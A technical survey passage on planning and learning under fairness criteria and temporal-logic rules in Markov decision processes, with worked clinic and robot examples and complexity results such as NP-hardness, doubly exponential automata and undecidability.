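At a capacity of 0.5, the clinic does the most good by treating all of group A and none of group B. Fairness criteria exclude this policy, some by adding a linear inequality and others by creating problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve even approximately unless P = NP. The difficulty depends largely on whether the policy can change how often each group arrives and whether the outcome must be fair on average or in every run.

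### Limits on treatment rates

Demographic parity requires the clinic to treat both groups at the same rate, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$|p_A-p_B|\le\varepsilon,\qquad p_g=\frac{\rho(g,\text{treat})}{\rho(g,\text{treat})+\rho(g,\text{defer})}.$$

In the clinic the denominator is always 1/2, so parity amounts to two linear inequalities. With $\varepsilon=0$, the best policy is to toss a fair coin for each patient, which lowers the benefit from 0.50 to 0.40. A tolerance of 0.1 allows rates of 0.55 and 0.45 and raises the benefit to 0.41. Parity doesn't guarantee anyone treatment, because a clinic that treats nobody also satisfies it.

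Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who qualify, such as patients in urgent need. Suppose 60% of group A's patients and 20% of group B's are urgent. If the clinic treats exactly these patients, it uses 40% of days and satisfies equal opportunity, because the treatment rate among urgent patients is 1 in both groups. It fails demographic parity, because the overall treatment rates are 0.6 and 0.2. Equal opportunity is also linear, provided that the policy doesn't affect how many patients in each group are urgent.

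A floor requires $p_g\ge f$ for each group. With a floor of 0.2, the clinic treats 80% of A and 20% of B, for a benefit of 0.46.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, extended parity and equal opportunity from one-off decisions to MDPs. They separate the decision-maker's reward, such as a bank's profit, from the individual's, such as receiving a loan, and compare the average individual reward across groups. Each run of their loan model follows one applicant, whose group never changes, whereas each run of the clinic model follows the clinic, and the group changes from day to day. In both models, however, the policy cannot change a group's total share of the occupancy measure, so a linear programme finds the best fair policy in polynomial time.

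The best fair policy may have to randomise. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the majority receives an average reward of 0.5 under every policy, while the minority receives 0 or 1 depending on a single action. The two averages are equal only if the policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. If both actions gave the minority 0, no policy would achieve parity. Parity is always achievable when the individual's reward depends only on the action, as with a loan, because the bank can ignore the applicant's state and lend to everyone with the same probability.

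### Objectives that favour the worse-off

A designer can change what the clinic maximises instead of limiting treatment rates. Let $u_A=p_A$ and $u_B=0.6\,p_B$ be the average benefit per patient in each group. The max-min criterion maximises the smaller of the two. This becomes a linear programme with one extra unknown $z$: maximise $z$ subject to $u_A\ge z$ and $u_B\ge z$. The clinic then treats 37.5% of A and 62.5% of B, so patients in each group gain 0.375 on average.

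Generalised Gini welfare is less extreme. It ranks the groups from worst-off to best-off and gives the worse-off groups larger weights:

$$G(u)=w_1u_{(1)}+\dots+w_nu_{(n)},\qquad w_1\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge0,$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest outcome. The ranking depends on the policy, which looks like a source of difficulty. But giving the largest weight to the lowest outcome produces the smallest weighted sum of any assignment of the weights. $G$ is therefore a minimum of linear functions, which makes it concave, and a linear programme can maximise it. Listing every assignment would take 3,628,800 inequalities for ten groups, but a standard reformulation needs only about $n^2$.

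In the clinic, the best policy changes abruptly with the weights. If the worse-off group has a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, the max-min policy is best. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, treating only group A is best. The switch happens when the worse-off group's weight is 0.625, because A loses 1.0 and B gains only 0.6 when a treatment moves from A to B.

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the outcomes, here $\sqrt{u_Au_B}$. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, place it in a family of averages:

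$$W_p(u)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. It approaches Nash welfare as $p$ tends to 0 and the lowest outcome as $p$ tends to minus infinity. For every $p$ below 1, the family satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which welfare rises when a better-off party gives part of its advantage to a worse-off one and nothing is lost in the transfer. In the clinic, 40% of the benefit is lost in the transfer, so the principle doesn't determine how much to transfer.

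Multiplying one group's outcomes by a constant doesn't change which policy has the highest Nash welfare. Group B's lower benefit therefore makes no difference, and the clinic treats both groups at the same rate, as it does under parity.

| Criterion | Rate for A | Rate for B | Benefit per day | Form when group sizes are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | linear objective |
| Floor of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.46 | linear constraint |
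| Demographic parity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | linear constraint |
| Nash welfare | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | concave objective |
| Gini welfare, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 | linear programme with extra unknowns |
| Max-min | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 | linear programme with one extra unknown |

All these problems are convex, so the general methods for convex objectives apply to them.

### When the policy changes who turns up

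Now suppose word gets around. After a day on which the clinic treats someone, the next patient comes from group A with probability 0.8. After a deferral, the next patient comes from A with probability only 0.2. The denominators in the treatment rates now depend on the policy, and exact parity becomes an equation between products of occupancies:

$$\rho(A,\text{treat})\,\rho(B,\text{defer})=\rho(A,\text{defer})\,\rho(B,\text{treat}).$$

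Two policies show that this constraint is non-convex. If the clinic treats everyone, 80% of its patients in the long run come from A and 20% from B, and both groups have a treatment rate of 1. If it treats nobody, the shares are 20% and 80%, and both rates are 0. Each policy satisfies parity exactly. Here is their even mixture:

| | Share from A | Share from B | A treated | B treated | Rate for A | Rate for B |
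|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Treat nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The mixture treats 80% of A and 20% of B. The same gap can arise in a health service with two clinics of equal size, each following one of the policies. Each clinic satisfies parity exactly, but the treatment rates across the whole service differ by 60 percentage points. The designer therefore has to decide whether parity applies to each clinic or to the whole service.

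A fixed floor doesn't have this problem. The requirement $p_A\ge0.3$ is equivalent to

$$\rho(A,\text{treat})-0.3\,\big(\rho(A,\text{treat})+\rho(A,\text{defer})\big)\ge0,$$

which is linear however the group sizes vary. If two policies each treat at least 30% of the patients from A, so does any mixture of them. Parity is harder because it compares one variable rate with another, whereas a floor compares a rate with a fixed number.

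This also suggests a way to plan under parity. A floor of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.55 on both rates are linear constraints, and together they guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. The designer may not know in advance which range is best, but can try a series of them. If the permitted gap is 0.1, about 90 linear programmes, with floors 0.01 apart and each ceiling 0.11 above its floor, are enough to find a policy that is at least as good as the best permitted one and has a gap of at most 0.11. The number of programmes doesn't grow with the number of groups, because all the groups share the same range.

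The same search finds the max-min policy for treatment rates, because the floors are linear for any proposed minimum rate. But if the clinic needs parity separately for each of $m$ illnesses, the search must cover about $90^m$ combinations of $m$ unknown ranges. In the extreme case, the states are grouped into many sets, and a policy must use the same action probabilities in every state of a set. The agent must then act as if it could not distinguish between states in the same set, and finding the best memoryless policy for such an agent is NP-hard.

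Wen and colleagues note that when a person's group can change during a run, as with income brackets, planning may be non-convex and their general algorithm may stop at a local optimum. One remedy is to define fairness by each person's starting group and store that group in the state. This fixes the group sizes again and makes parity a linear constraint, provided the policy may use the stored label.

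### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose the clinic tosses a coin at the start of each year and gives every treatment to the winning group. If the winner's outcome is 1 and the loser's is 0, each group's average is 0.5, so the Nash welfare of the average outcomes is 0.5. But one group gets nothing every year, so the average Nash welfare is 0. A policy that gives each group 0.49 every year scores 0.49 on both measures. Fan and colleagues use a similar example to argue for maximising the average welfare of outcomes, $\mathbb E[W(u)]$, instead of the welfare of average outcomes, $W(\mathbb E[u])$.

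For Nash welfare, tractability depends on whether the objective is the welfare of average outcomes or the average welfare. The welfare of average outcomes is a concave function of the occupancy measure, so polynomial-time algorithms can maximise it to any accuracy. Maximising the average welfare is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation better than some fixed factor.

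Fan and colleagues' proof uses a deterministic environment. The agent goes through a list of indivisible items, one state per item, and its action in each state decides who receives that item. The best policy therefore divides the items to maximise the geometric mean of the recipients' totals, a problem already known to be APX-hard. When there are only two recipients and they agree on the value of every item, the best division is the most even one, as in the problem of the two surgeons.

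The designer can't avoid the difficulty by weighting the groups. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time slots left. Driving between neighbourhoods A and B takes one slot, so the taxi can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each. Balance requires one ride in each. A weighted sum favours that plan over three rides in A only if B's weight is more than twice A's. It favours the plan over two rides in B only if A's weight is larger than B's, so no weights favour it over both alternatives.

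Their algorithm, RAVI, adds the rewards accumulated so far to the state. With $t$ steps left out of $T$, the best achievable average welfare is

$$V(s,R,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;V\big(s',\,R+\gamma^{T-t}r(s,a),\,t-1\big),$$

where $R$ is the list of accumulated rewards, one per group, and $V(s,R,0)=W(R)$. The algorithm rounds each entry of $R$ down to a multiple of $\alpha$ and works backwards from the end. For $d$ groups, its running time is of order $|S|^2|A|(T/\alpha)^d$. If welfare changes smoothly with the rewards, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees a policy within any chosen distance of the optimum.

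This is compatible with the hardness result because the running time is exponential in the number of groups. With 100 steps and $\alpha=1$, the last factor is 10,000 for two groups and 10 billion for five. The method therefore suits a clinic balancing outcomes between two groups, but not one balancing them across a thousand individual patients.

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a simulated taxi in a 15-by-15 grid with two to five queues of passengers. With five queues, RAVI's Nash welfare was 2.31, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative, an earlier learning method by Fan and colleagues. The fixed-weight method had a Nash welfare of zero for every number of queues. With two queues, RAVI's max-min welfare was 3.00, lower than the 4.07 achieved by a simple rotation between the best policies for each queue. The experiments used $\alpha=1$, which is coarser than the guarantee requires.

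*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds on the reward lost while the agent learns the model, and for Nash welfare both grow exponentially with the number of parties. Part of this growth occurs because Nash welfare is the product of the parties' total rewards, so with $n$ parties and totals of up to $H$ each, it can be as large as $H^n$.

### Fairness between individuals

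Parity between groups says nothing about how the clinic chooses within a group. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that decision-makers should treat similar individuals similarly. In an MDP, one can require

$$|\pi(\text{treat}\mid s)-\pi(\text{treat}\mid s')|\le D(s,s')$$

for every pair of patient types, where $D$ measures how different they are. A thousand types give 499,500 pairs, which a linear programme can handle if the policy doesn't affect how often each type turns up. Otherwise the action probabilities are ratios of occupancies with variable denominators, and the constraint can become non-convex in the same way as parity.

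Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, study a criterion based on merit. In any state, the agent may choose one action with a higher probability than another only if its long-term reward is higher. If each action is hiring a different job applicant, a firm may not favour one applicant over another who would be at least as good for it in the long run. Some optimal policy always satisfies this criterion, so when the model is known, the criterion can be met without losing any reward. It does not protect group B in the clinic. If a patient from each group arrived on the same day, the clinic could always choose the one from A, since treating that patient yields more reward.

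The fairness constraint slows learning, because the agent must be fair even to the people it encounters before it knows which action is better. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a corridor of $n$ states. In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state has a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may have a reward of 1. Until the agent has seen the last state, it can't rule out that both actions are equally good, so it must choose between them with equal probability. To reach the end it needs $n-1$ forward moves in a row, which takes $2^n-2$ steps on average. With 30 states that is about a billion steps, whereas an agent free to explore could get there in 29.

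With $k$ actions, the bound grows like $k^n$. Letting the agent favour a worse action by a small margin in probability doesn't help much, since with two actions and a margin of 0.1 the bound still grows like $1.67^n$. The *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in a bandit problem, which has only one state, the corresponding lower bound is about $k^3$ steps. The exponential growth therefore comes from the agent having to make many choices in sequence before it learns anything.

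A relaxation that works better lets the agent favour a worse action if the difference in long-term reward is at most $\alpha$. Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm Fair-E³ acts at random in unfamiliar states until it has good estimates of every action's value. In familiar states it removes all actions that look clearly worse than the best one, then plans with the rest, either to collect reward or to reach an unfamiliar state. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and they prove that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. With two actions, the exponential factor is about 1,000 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about $10^{30}$ for 0.99.

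Jabbari and colleagues asked whether any meaningful notion of fairness avoids this difficulty. Parity between groups seems to be a candidate, because choosing actions uniformly at random satisfies it from the start if the individual's reward depends only on the action. Wen and colleagues' agent therefore explores in this way and then switches to the best fair policy for its estimated model. Its loss over $N$ episodes grows roughly like $N^{2/3}$. But exploration must be longer if random choices seldom reach some state. Its length grows in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest share of time that random exploration gives to any state and action. In the corridor, $\lambda$ is exponentially small, so this guarantee also requires exponentially long exploration.

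### What parity costs over time

The price of fairness is the fraction of the best achievable reward that a decision-maker gives up to be fair. For parity in the clinic, it is $1-0.40/0.50=20\%$. In Wen and colleagues' loan simulation, based partly on American credit scores, it was only 0.3%. Without a fairness constraint, the bank's reward was 10.43 and the gap between the groups' discounted lending rates was 0.42. Limiting the gap to 0.10 reduced the reward to 10.40. A version of the method that ignored how lending affects applicants' later creditworthiness exceeded this limit, with a gap of 0.14. A version that allowed for arbitrary changes in the applicants achieved exact parity, but its reward fell to 10.00. Wen and colleagues chose several of the model's parameters by hand, so although the simulation shows that fairness can require giving up little reward, it doesn't establish that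 this is true for real banks.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) considers a lender whose decisions change people's credit scores. Its fairness criterion limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the decisions. For a single round of lending, the paper proves that the price of fairness, the share of profit lost by meeting the criterion, can approach 100% as the permitted gap shrinks, even if the two groups are almost identical. For example, if the only profitable borrowers are 1% of group A and everyone else in both groups would default, all the profit comes from loans that widen the gap.

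Over many rounds, the profit lost to fairness can disappear. Jabbari and Wang's investment policy lends to everyone whose score is expected to rise, including people the lender initially expects to lose money on. Because scores have a maximum, eligible members of both groups eventually reach it, which closes the gap between them and earns the lender the highest possible profit from each. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap and earned more total profit than either maximising immediate profit or enforcing equal averages in each round.

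The proofs assume that the lender never makes a loan that it expects both to lose money and to lower the borrower's score. In the version where scores change after every loan, eligible borrowers must also rarely fail to repay. More importantly for the clinic, the lender has no capacity limit, so a loan to someone in B never prevents a loan to someone in A. When the clinic is at full capacity, each treatment for B leaves one fewer for A, so patience alone doesn't remove the clinic's 20% loss.

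The result also depends on measuring people's circumstances rather than the decisions they receive. Jabbari and Wang start from a 2018 finding by Lydia Liu and colleagues that repeatedly enforcing parity in lending can widen the gap in scores, because borrowers who default end up worse off. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes equalising each group's average gain in qualification over time. If people never change groups, that criterion is linear in the occupancy measure, with the individual's gain in qualification as the reward.

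A constraint on the average over time can still allow long periods of unequal treatment. A clinic that treats only group A in its first year and only group B in its second satisfies parity over the two years. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023) require fairness between groups at every time step. For demographic parity between fixed groups, this adds a pair of linear inequalities per step, so a planner who knows the model can still use a linear programme.

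Even when a fairness criterion is tractable, an algorithm that doesn't exploit its form can miss the optimum. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each group its own policy and requires nearly equal returns on every task. A single linear programme could solve this for a small known model, because each group has its own occupancy measure and the constraints are jointly linear in these measures. The proposed algorithm instead updates one group's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, which, as the paper acknowledges, may miss the optimum. If the clinic began by treating 20% of each group and allowed no gap, such an algorithm could never change either rate, even though treating 50% of each group would be better for everyone.

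Causal fairness criteria cannot be checked by counting decisions alone. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests its method on demographic parity, using data from 100 to 2,000 simulated people over 20 steps. Among the methods that did not act at random, this method came closest to parity. Random decisions achieve parity but are useless, so a parity score means little unless the reward is reported with it.

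Equal opportunity is also hard to measure, because the decision-maker often can't see who was qualified. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equality among accepted applicants doesn't imply equality in the whole population. The equal-opportunity gap measured among accepted applicants is always zero, because every qualified person in that group has been accepted.

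One can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this can introduce a bias of its own. For the gap in average qualification between groups 1 and 0, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_1e_1-r_0e_0),$$

where $r_g$ is the group's rejection rate and $e_g$ is the average prediction error among those rejected. If the bank rejects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, and overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points in both, the measured gap is off by 3 points even though the predictor is equally wrong about both groups. An algorithm that minimises the measured gap may therefore learn to exploit the prediction errors. To keep the true gap below a given limit, it is enough to keep both the measured gap and the bias below half that limit. In partly simulated environments, an algorithm based on this idea was about as fair and as profitable as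 one that could see every outcome.

With more than two groups, overlaps between them greatly increase the number of comparisons. For example, ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) develops algorithms for cases where auditing every such group one by one would take too long.

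## Rules written in logic

A clinic's manager may set rules such as "if we treat more than 70% of group A, we must treat at least 30% of group B", or "whenever we defer a patient from B, we must later treat one". These rules join simpler conditions with words like "and", "or", "if", "always" and "later". How hard it is to plan under a rule depends on which of these words it uses, and on whether the conditions they join are about averages or about events within a single run.

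### And, or, if

Joining linear limits with "and" only adds inequalities to the same linear programme.

"Or" is different. Suppose the clinic can treat patients on half of all days, so that $p_A+p_B\le1$, and has two further rules:

1. If it treats more than 70% of group A, it must treat at least 30% of group B.
2. It must treat either at least 40% of group B, enough to employ a specialist nurse, or at most 10%, few enough to manage without one.

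An "if ... then" rule is an "or" in disguise. The first rule requires $p_A\le0.7$ or $p_B\ge0.3$. Each rule offers two alternatives, so the planner has four linear programmes to solve:

| Alternative for rule 1 | Alternative for rule 2 | Best rates for A and B | Benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_A\le0.7$ | $p_B\le0.1$ | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.38 |
| $p_A\le0.7$ | $p_B\ge0.4$ | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.42 |
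| $p_B\ge0.3$ | $p_B\le0.1$ | impossible | none |
| $p_B\ge0.3$ | $p_B\ge0.4$ | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.42 |

The best policy treats 60% of A and 40% of B. The permitted policies form a union of convex regions, which may not be convex. An even mixture of the first two policies in the table treats 65% of A and 25% of B, which breaks the second rule.

With $n$ such rules there can be $2^n$ linear programmes. No polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, because clinic rules can express 3-SAT. Suppose a clinic has one patient group for each variable, enough capacity for everybody, and a rule that it must treat all of a group or none of it. If $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ that is treated, each clause becomes a linear limit. For example, "1 is true, 2 is false or 3 is true" becomes $p_1+(1-p_2)+p_3\ge1$. Any policy that meets these limits and the all-or-none rules gives a solution to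 the 3-SAT problem.

Engineers usually give such problems to an integer programming solver. They add an unknown $z$ that must be 0 or 1 and write the first rule as $p_A\le0.7+0.3z$ and $p_B\ge0.3z$. Setting $z=0$ selects the first alternative and $z=1$ the second. If the solver treats both rules this way and lets the new unknowns take any value between 0 and 1, solving one linear programme gives an upper bound of 0.47 on the benefit of any policy that satisfies the rules. Branch-and-bound then lowers this bound to the optimum, 0.42, often without checking every combination of 0s and 1s.

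A planner can handle an "or" between events in the same run by calculating a single probability, whereas an "or" between two probability limits needs two programmes. Suppose a clinic opens on Saturday in half of all weeks and on Sunday in the others. It satisfies "open on Saturday or Sunday" every week, but it fails "open on Saturday with probability at least 0.9, or on Sunday with probability at least 0.9", because it opens on each day with probability 0.5.

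### Rules about order in time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is a standard language for rules about single runs. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including $\mathbf G$ for "always", $\mathbf F$ for "now or at some later time", $\mathbf X$ for "at the next step" and $\mathbf U$ for "until". Three short formulas show what it can express:

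- $\mathbf G\,\neg c$: the clinic never closes.
- $\mathbf F\,v$: an inspector visits at some point.
- $\mathbf G(d\rightarrow\mathbf F\,t)$: whenever the clinic defers a patient from B, it later treats a patient from B.

The clinic's state records only today's patient, so it does not show whether a treatment is still owed under the third rule. The standard method adds this information with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of memory states that reads the run one step at a time. The third formula needs two memory states. A deferral from B moves the automaton to "owing", and a treatment from B moves it back to "settled". A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in "settled" on infinitely many days.

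The planner next combines the automaton with the MDP. Each of the four new states pairs today's patient with the current memory state. This is the same technique as adding the spent budget to the state. In the combined model, the planner looks for end components, sets of states where the agent can stay forever and keep returning to every state in the set. If an end component contains a "settled" state, an agent that reaches the component can satisfy the formula with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching such a component, which a linear programme can compute.

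Other formulas need a more general test for success. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes the usual one, the parity condition. Each state has a whole-number priority, and a run succeeds if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Every LTL formula has an automaton with a parity condition.

In the clinic, all four combined states form a suitable end component, so the third rule is easy to satisfy, but it gives group B very little. The clinic can satisfy it by treating only every thousandth patient from B, which keeps the average benefit close to 0.50. If the clinic treats only the 10th, 100th, 1,000th patient from B, and so on, the share of such treatments tends to zero and the long-run average benefit is exactly 0.50.

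A deadline makes the rule stronger. Suppose the clinic must treat at least one of any $k$ consecutive patients from B. The automaton now counts deferrals since the last treatment, which takes $k$ memory states and one more for a violation. The clinic does best by treating exactly every $k$-th patient from B and using the rest of its capacity for A. The benefit is then $0.5-0.2/k$, which is 0.40 for $k=2$ and 0.48 for $k=10$.

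### Why long formulas are expensive

The method takes time polynomial in the size of the combined model, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, with about $2^{2^n}$ memory states for a formula of length around $n$.

Suppose the clinic records $n$ yes-or-no facts about each patient and an alarm sounds once. A fairly short formula can require that the first patient after the alarm has the same record as some patient before it, because it only has to require that the two agree on each fact. But an automaton that reads the run day by day must store which records have already appeared. Five facts allow 32 records and therefore about 4.3 billion possible sets of records.

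A smaller automaton could guess which earlier patient will match and store only that record. This works for some questions about systems without randomness, but an agent in an MDP cannot rely on guesses about future random events. The standard method therefore uses a deterministic automaton, or one that makes only a limited kind of guess.

Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995) that planning for an LTL formula in an MDP takes time polynomial in the model and doubly exponential in the formula, and that the double exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. Unlike an NP-hardness result, this lower bound does not depend on P ≠ NP, so it still holds despite the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Engineers mostly write short formulas, so the bound matters less than it seems to. For example, the automaton for "one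 in every ten" has eleven states, so a model with a million states adds more to the computation than the rule does.

### Several formulas with probability thresholds

A designer may have several temporal rules that the agent cannot be certain of satisfying together. Suppose a hospital robot should keep returning to a ward with probability at least 0.8 and keep inspecting a storeroom with probability at least 0.4. It first chooses between a corridor and a lift, and cannot come back from either. The corridor leads to a wing with a ward but no storeroom. With probability 0.7 the lift reaches a floor that has both, and otherwise it gets stuck forever.

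The robot has to randomise at the start because neither the corridor nor the lift is enough by itself. Taking the corridor satisfies the first rule with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, while taking the lift satisfies each with probability 0.7. If the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.4 and the lift otherwise, it satisfies the first rule with probability $0.4+0.6\times0.7=0.82$ and the second with probability $0.6\times0.7=0.42$. On the upper floor it also needs memory to alternate between the two rooms.

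Kousha Etessami and colleagues showed how to find such policies in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2007). Their method combines the MDP with an automaton for each formula. For each set of formulas, it then finds the end components in which the agent can satisfy them all. The agent eventually commits to one of these components. The unknowns in the linear programme are the expected number of times the agent takes each action before committing and the probability that it commits in each state. Flow constraints link these numbers, as they do occupancies. Each threshold adds one inequality, which requires the total probability of committing to components that satisfy the formula to be at least the threshold.

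The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP for a fixed list of formulas, but can grow exponentially with the number of formulas because the agent may have to keep track of all of them. Etessami and colleagues also compute an approximate trade-off curve, which would show the robot's designer how much storeroom inspection must be given up for each extra percentage point for the ward. In 2011 Vojtěch Forejt and colleagues added limits on expected total cost, so a designer can combine temporal rules with the budgets of an ordinary constrained MDP. All these limits must hold together, and replacing the "and" between two thresholds with an "or" again doubles the number of programmes.

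### Rules that finite data cannot settle

The methods described so far assume a known model. A learning agent has to estimate the model from experience, and for many temporal formulas no sample size fixed in advance is enough.

Suppose a robot chooses between two doors at the start of each run and can't turn back. Behind the first door, an exit opens with a tiny probability $q$ at every step, and behind the second, the exit never opens. The rule is $\mathbf F\,e$, "leave through the exit at some point". The robot satisfies it with probability 1 if it chooses the first door, however small $q$ is, and with probability 0 if it chooses the second.

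Suppose $N$ steps of practice are enough to learn a good policy. Set $q=1/(100N)$. Then the robot sees an exit open during practice with probability at most 1%. Otherwise, its data look the same whichever door is right. So for at least one of the two arrangements, its final policy reaches the exit with probability barely above one half.

Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin generalised this argument in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022). They consider the usual guarantee in learning theory, which requires the algorithm to return a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP, the permitted error and the permitted probability of failure. They prove that this guarantee is possible only for formulas that are always decided within some fixed number of steps. It is possible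 for "leave within 100 steps", because when $q$ is tiny both doors almost always fail and the choice hardly matters. It is impossible for "leave at some point" and "never crash", which have no such limit on the number of steps.

The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every MDP, but extra knowledge can make a guarantee possible. If the designer knows that any exit that can open does so with probability at least 0.01 per step, then after 459 steps without an opening, the robot can conclude with 99% confidence that an exit cannot open. However, the robot cannot verify the 0.01 minimum from its own data.

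Another remedy is to change the objective. Rajeev Alur and colleagues (2023) studied a discounted version of LTL, in which later events count for less, so events within a finite horizon determine almost all of the objective's value. But a robot with this objective may choose a door that often leads to a quick exit and sometimes to none over a slower door that always leads to one. For designers who want to keep the original formula, Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues (2024) showed that a learner can approach an optimal policy for any LTL formula as its data grow without bound, though with no way to tell how close it is.

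### Rules that compare runs

Some rules cannot be checked one run at a time. For example, a privacy rule might require that an outsider who sees the clinic's appointment times learns nothing about which patients are from group B. This rule compares the probabilities of the same appointment times for different patients, so a single run cannot satisfy or break it. Computer scientists call such rules hyperproperties, or probabilistic hyperproperties if they compare probabilities.

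In general, it is undecidable whether any policy can satisfy these rules, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every input, even with unlimited time. Erika Ábrahám and colleagues proved this for one logic in 2020, and Rayna Dimitrova, Bernd Finkbeiner and Hazem Torfah proved it for another the same year. One source of the difficulty is that a rule can require the same actions in runs that pass through different states. The agent must then plan as if it could not see the state, and such planning is known to be undecidable over an unlimited time. Ábrahám and colleagues found that the question becomes decidable if policies must be deterministic and memoryless, since there are only finitely many such policies to check.

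A much simpler class of rules covers many practical comparisons. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (2025), Lina Gerlach and colleagues consider rules that compare the probabilities of reaching different sets of states. For example, a hospital may want each patient to have the same chance of seeing either of two doctors. Both probabilities are linear in the flow through the model, so requiring them to be equal adds one linear equation. Their program handled such rules orders of magnitude faster than tools for more general logics.

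Requiring a deterministic policy makes even this comparison hard. If the hospital must always send patients with the same condition to the same doctor, it has to split the conditions into two groups with equal total probability, which is the same problem as in the example of the two surgeons.

### Limits on a whole population at every step

A company with thousands of robots might require that at most 20% of them are in a certain corridor at any time. With so many robots, the share in each place is close to the probability that a single robot is there, so the rule limits the probability distribution over states at every step. If the number of steps is fixed, the rule adds only a fixed number of linear inequalities, as with stepwise fairness. With no limit on the number of steps, there are infinitely many inequalities, and it may be impossible to tell when to stop checking them.

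Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the share of robots in the corridor follows a linear recurrence. Each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The order of the sequence is the number of terms in the shortest such sum. Deciding whether the share is ever exactly 20% means deciding whether the sequence "share minus 20%" ever reaches zero, which is the Skolem problem. S. Akshay and colleagues proved in 2015 that the general Skolem problem translates into questions of this kind about Markov chains, so an algorithm for either would solve the other.

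Deciding whether the share ever exceeds 20% is no easier. If an integer sequence $u_n$ follows a linear recurrence, so does $u_n^2-1$, which is negative exactly when $u_n=0$. An algorithm that detects negative terms would therefore also detect zeros.

The Skolem problem, which is to decide whether a linear recurrence sequence contains a zero, is still open. A computer can calculate terms until it finds a zero, but if there is none, the search never ends. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (September 2026), an algorithm exists for sequences of order at most 4, but none is known to work for order 5 and above. Another algorithm covers all orders, but it is impractical, and its correctness depends on an unproved conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that a proof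 that large zeros do not exist would settle the problem.

These hardness results therefore differ in kind from those for hyperproperties. Mathematicians have proved that no general algorithm exists for the hyperproperty logics, but they do not know whether one exists for limits on a population from a given starting point.

The problem becomes easy if the company can also choose where the robots start. Suppose robots in two rooms swap places at every step and no room may hold more than 60% of them. If they all start in one room, the limit is broken at every step, but if half start in each room, it always holds. Akshay, Blaise Genest and Nikhil Vyas (2018) proved that a suitable start and policy can be found in polynomial time whenever the limits are linear. If any starting distribution works, then so does one that some policy leaves unchanged. This is because the average of the distributions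 over the first $T$ steps also obeys the limits, which are convex, and these averages approach such an unchanging distribution as $T$ grows. A linear programme can search for one.

For a fixed starting distribution, planners can look for a certificate instead. Akshay and colleagues (2023) search for a region, described by linear inequalities, that contains the starting distribution and lies within the limit, and that the distribution never leaves under the chosen policy. Finding such a region proves that the policy is safe forever, but a failed search is inconclusive because the right region may have a more complicated shape.

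### Rules enforced against an adversary

So far, everything outside the agent's control has been random. A designer worried about sabotage may want a rule to hold whatever an opponent does. In the earlier example, the two-day clinic may treat one patient under a guaranteed limit, and its best expected benefit is 0.9 when arrivals are random. If an opponent chooses who arrives, the opponent sends a patient from B on both days, and the clinic can guarantee a benefit of only 0.6. Both values are calculated backwards, but the second calculation uses the minimum over arrivals instead of the average.

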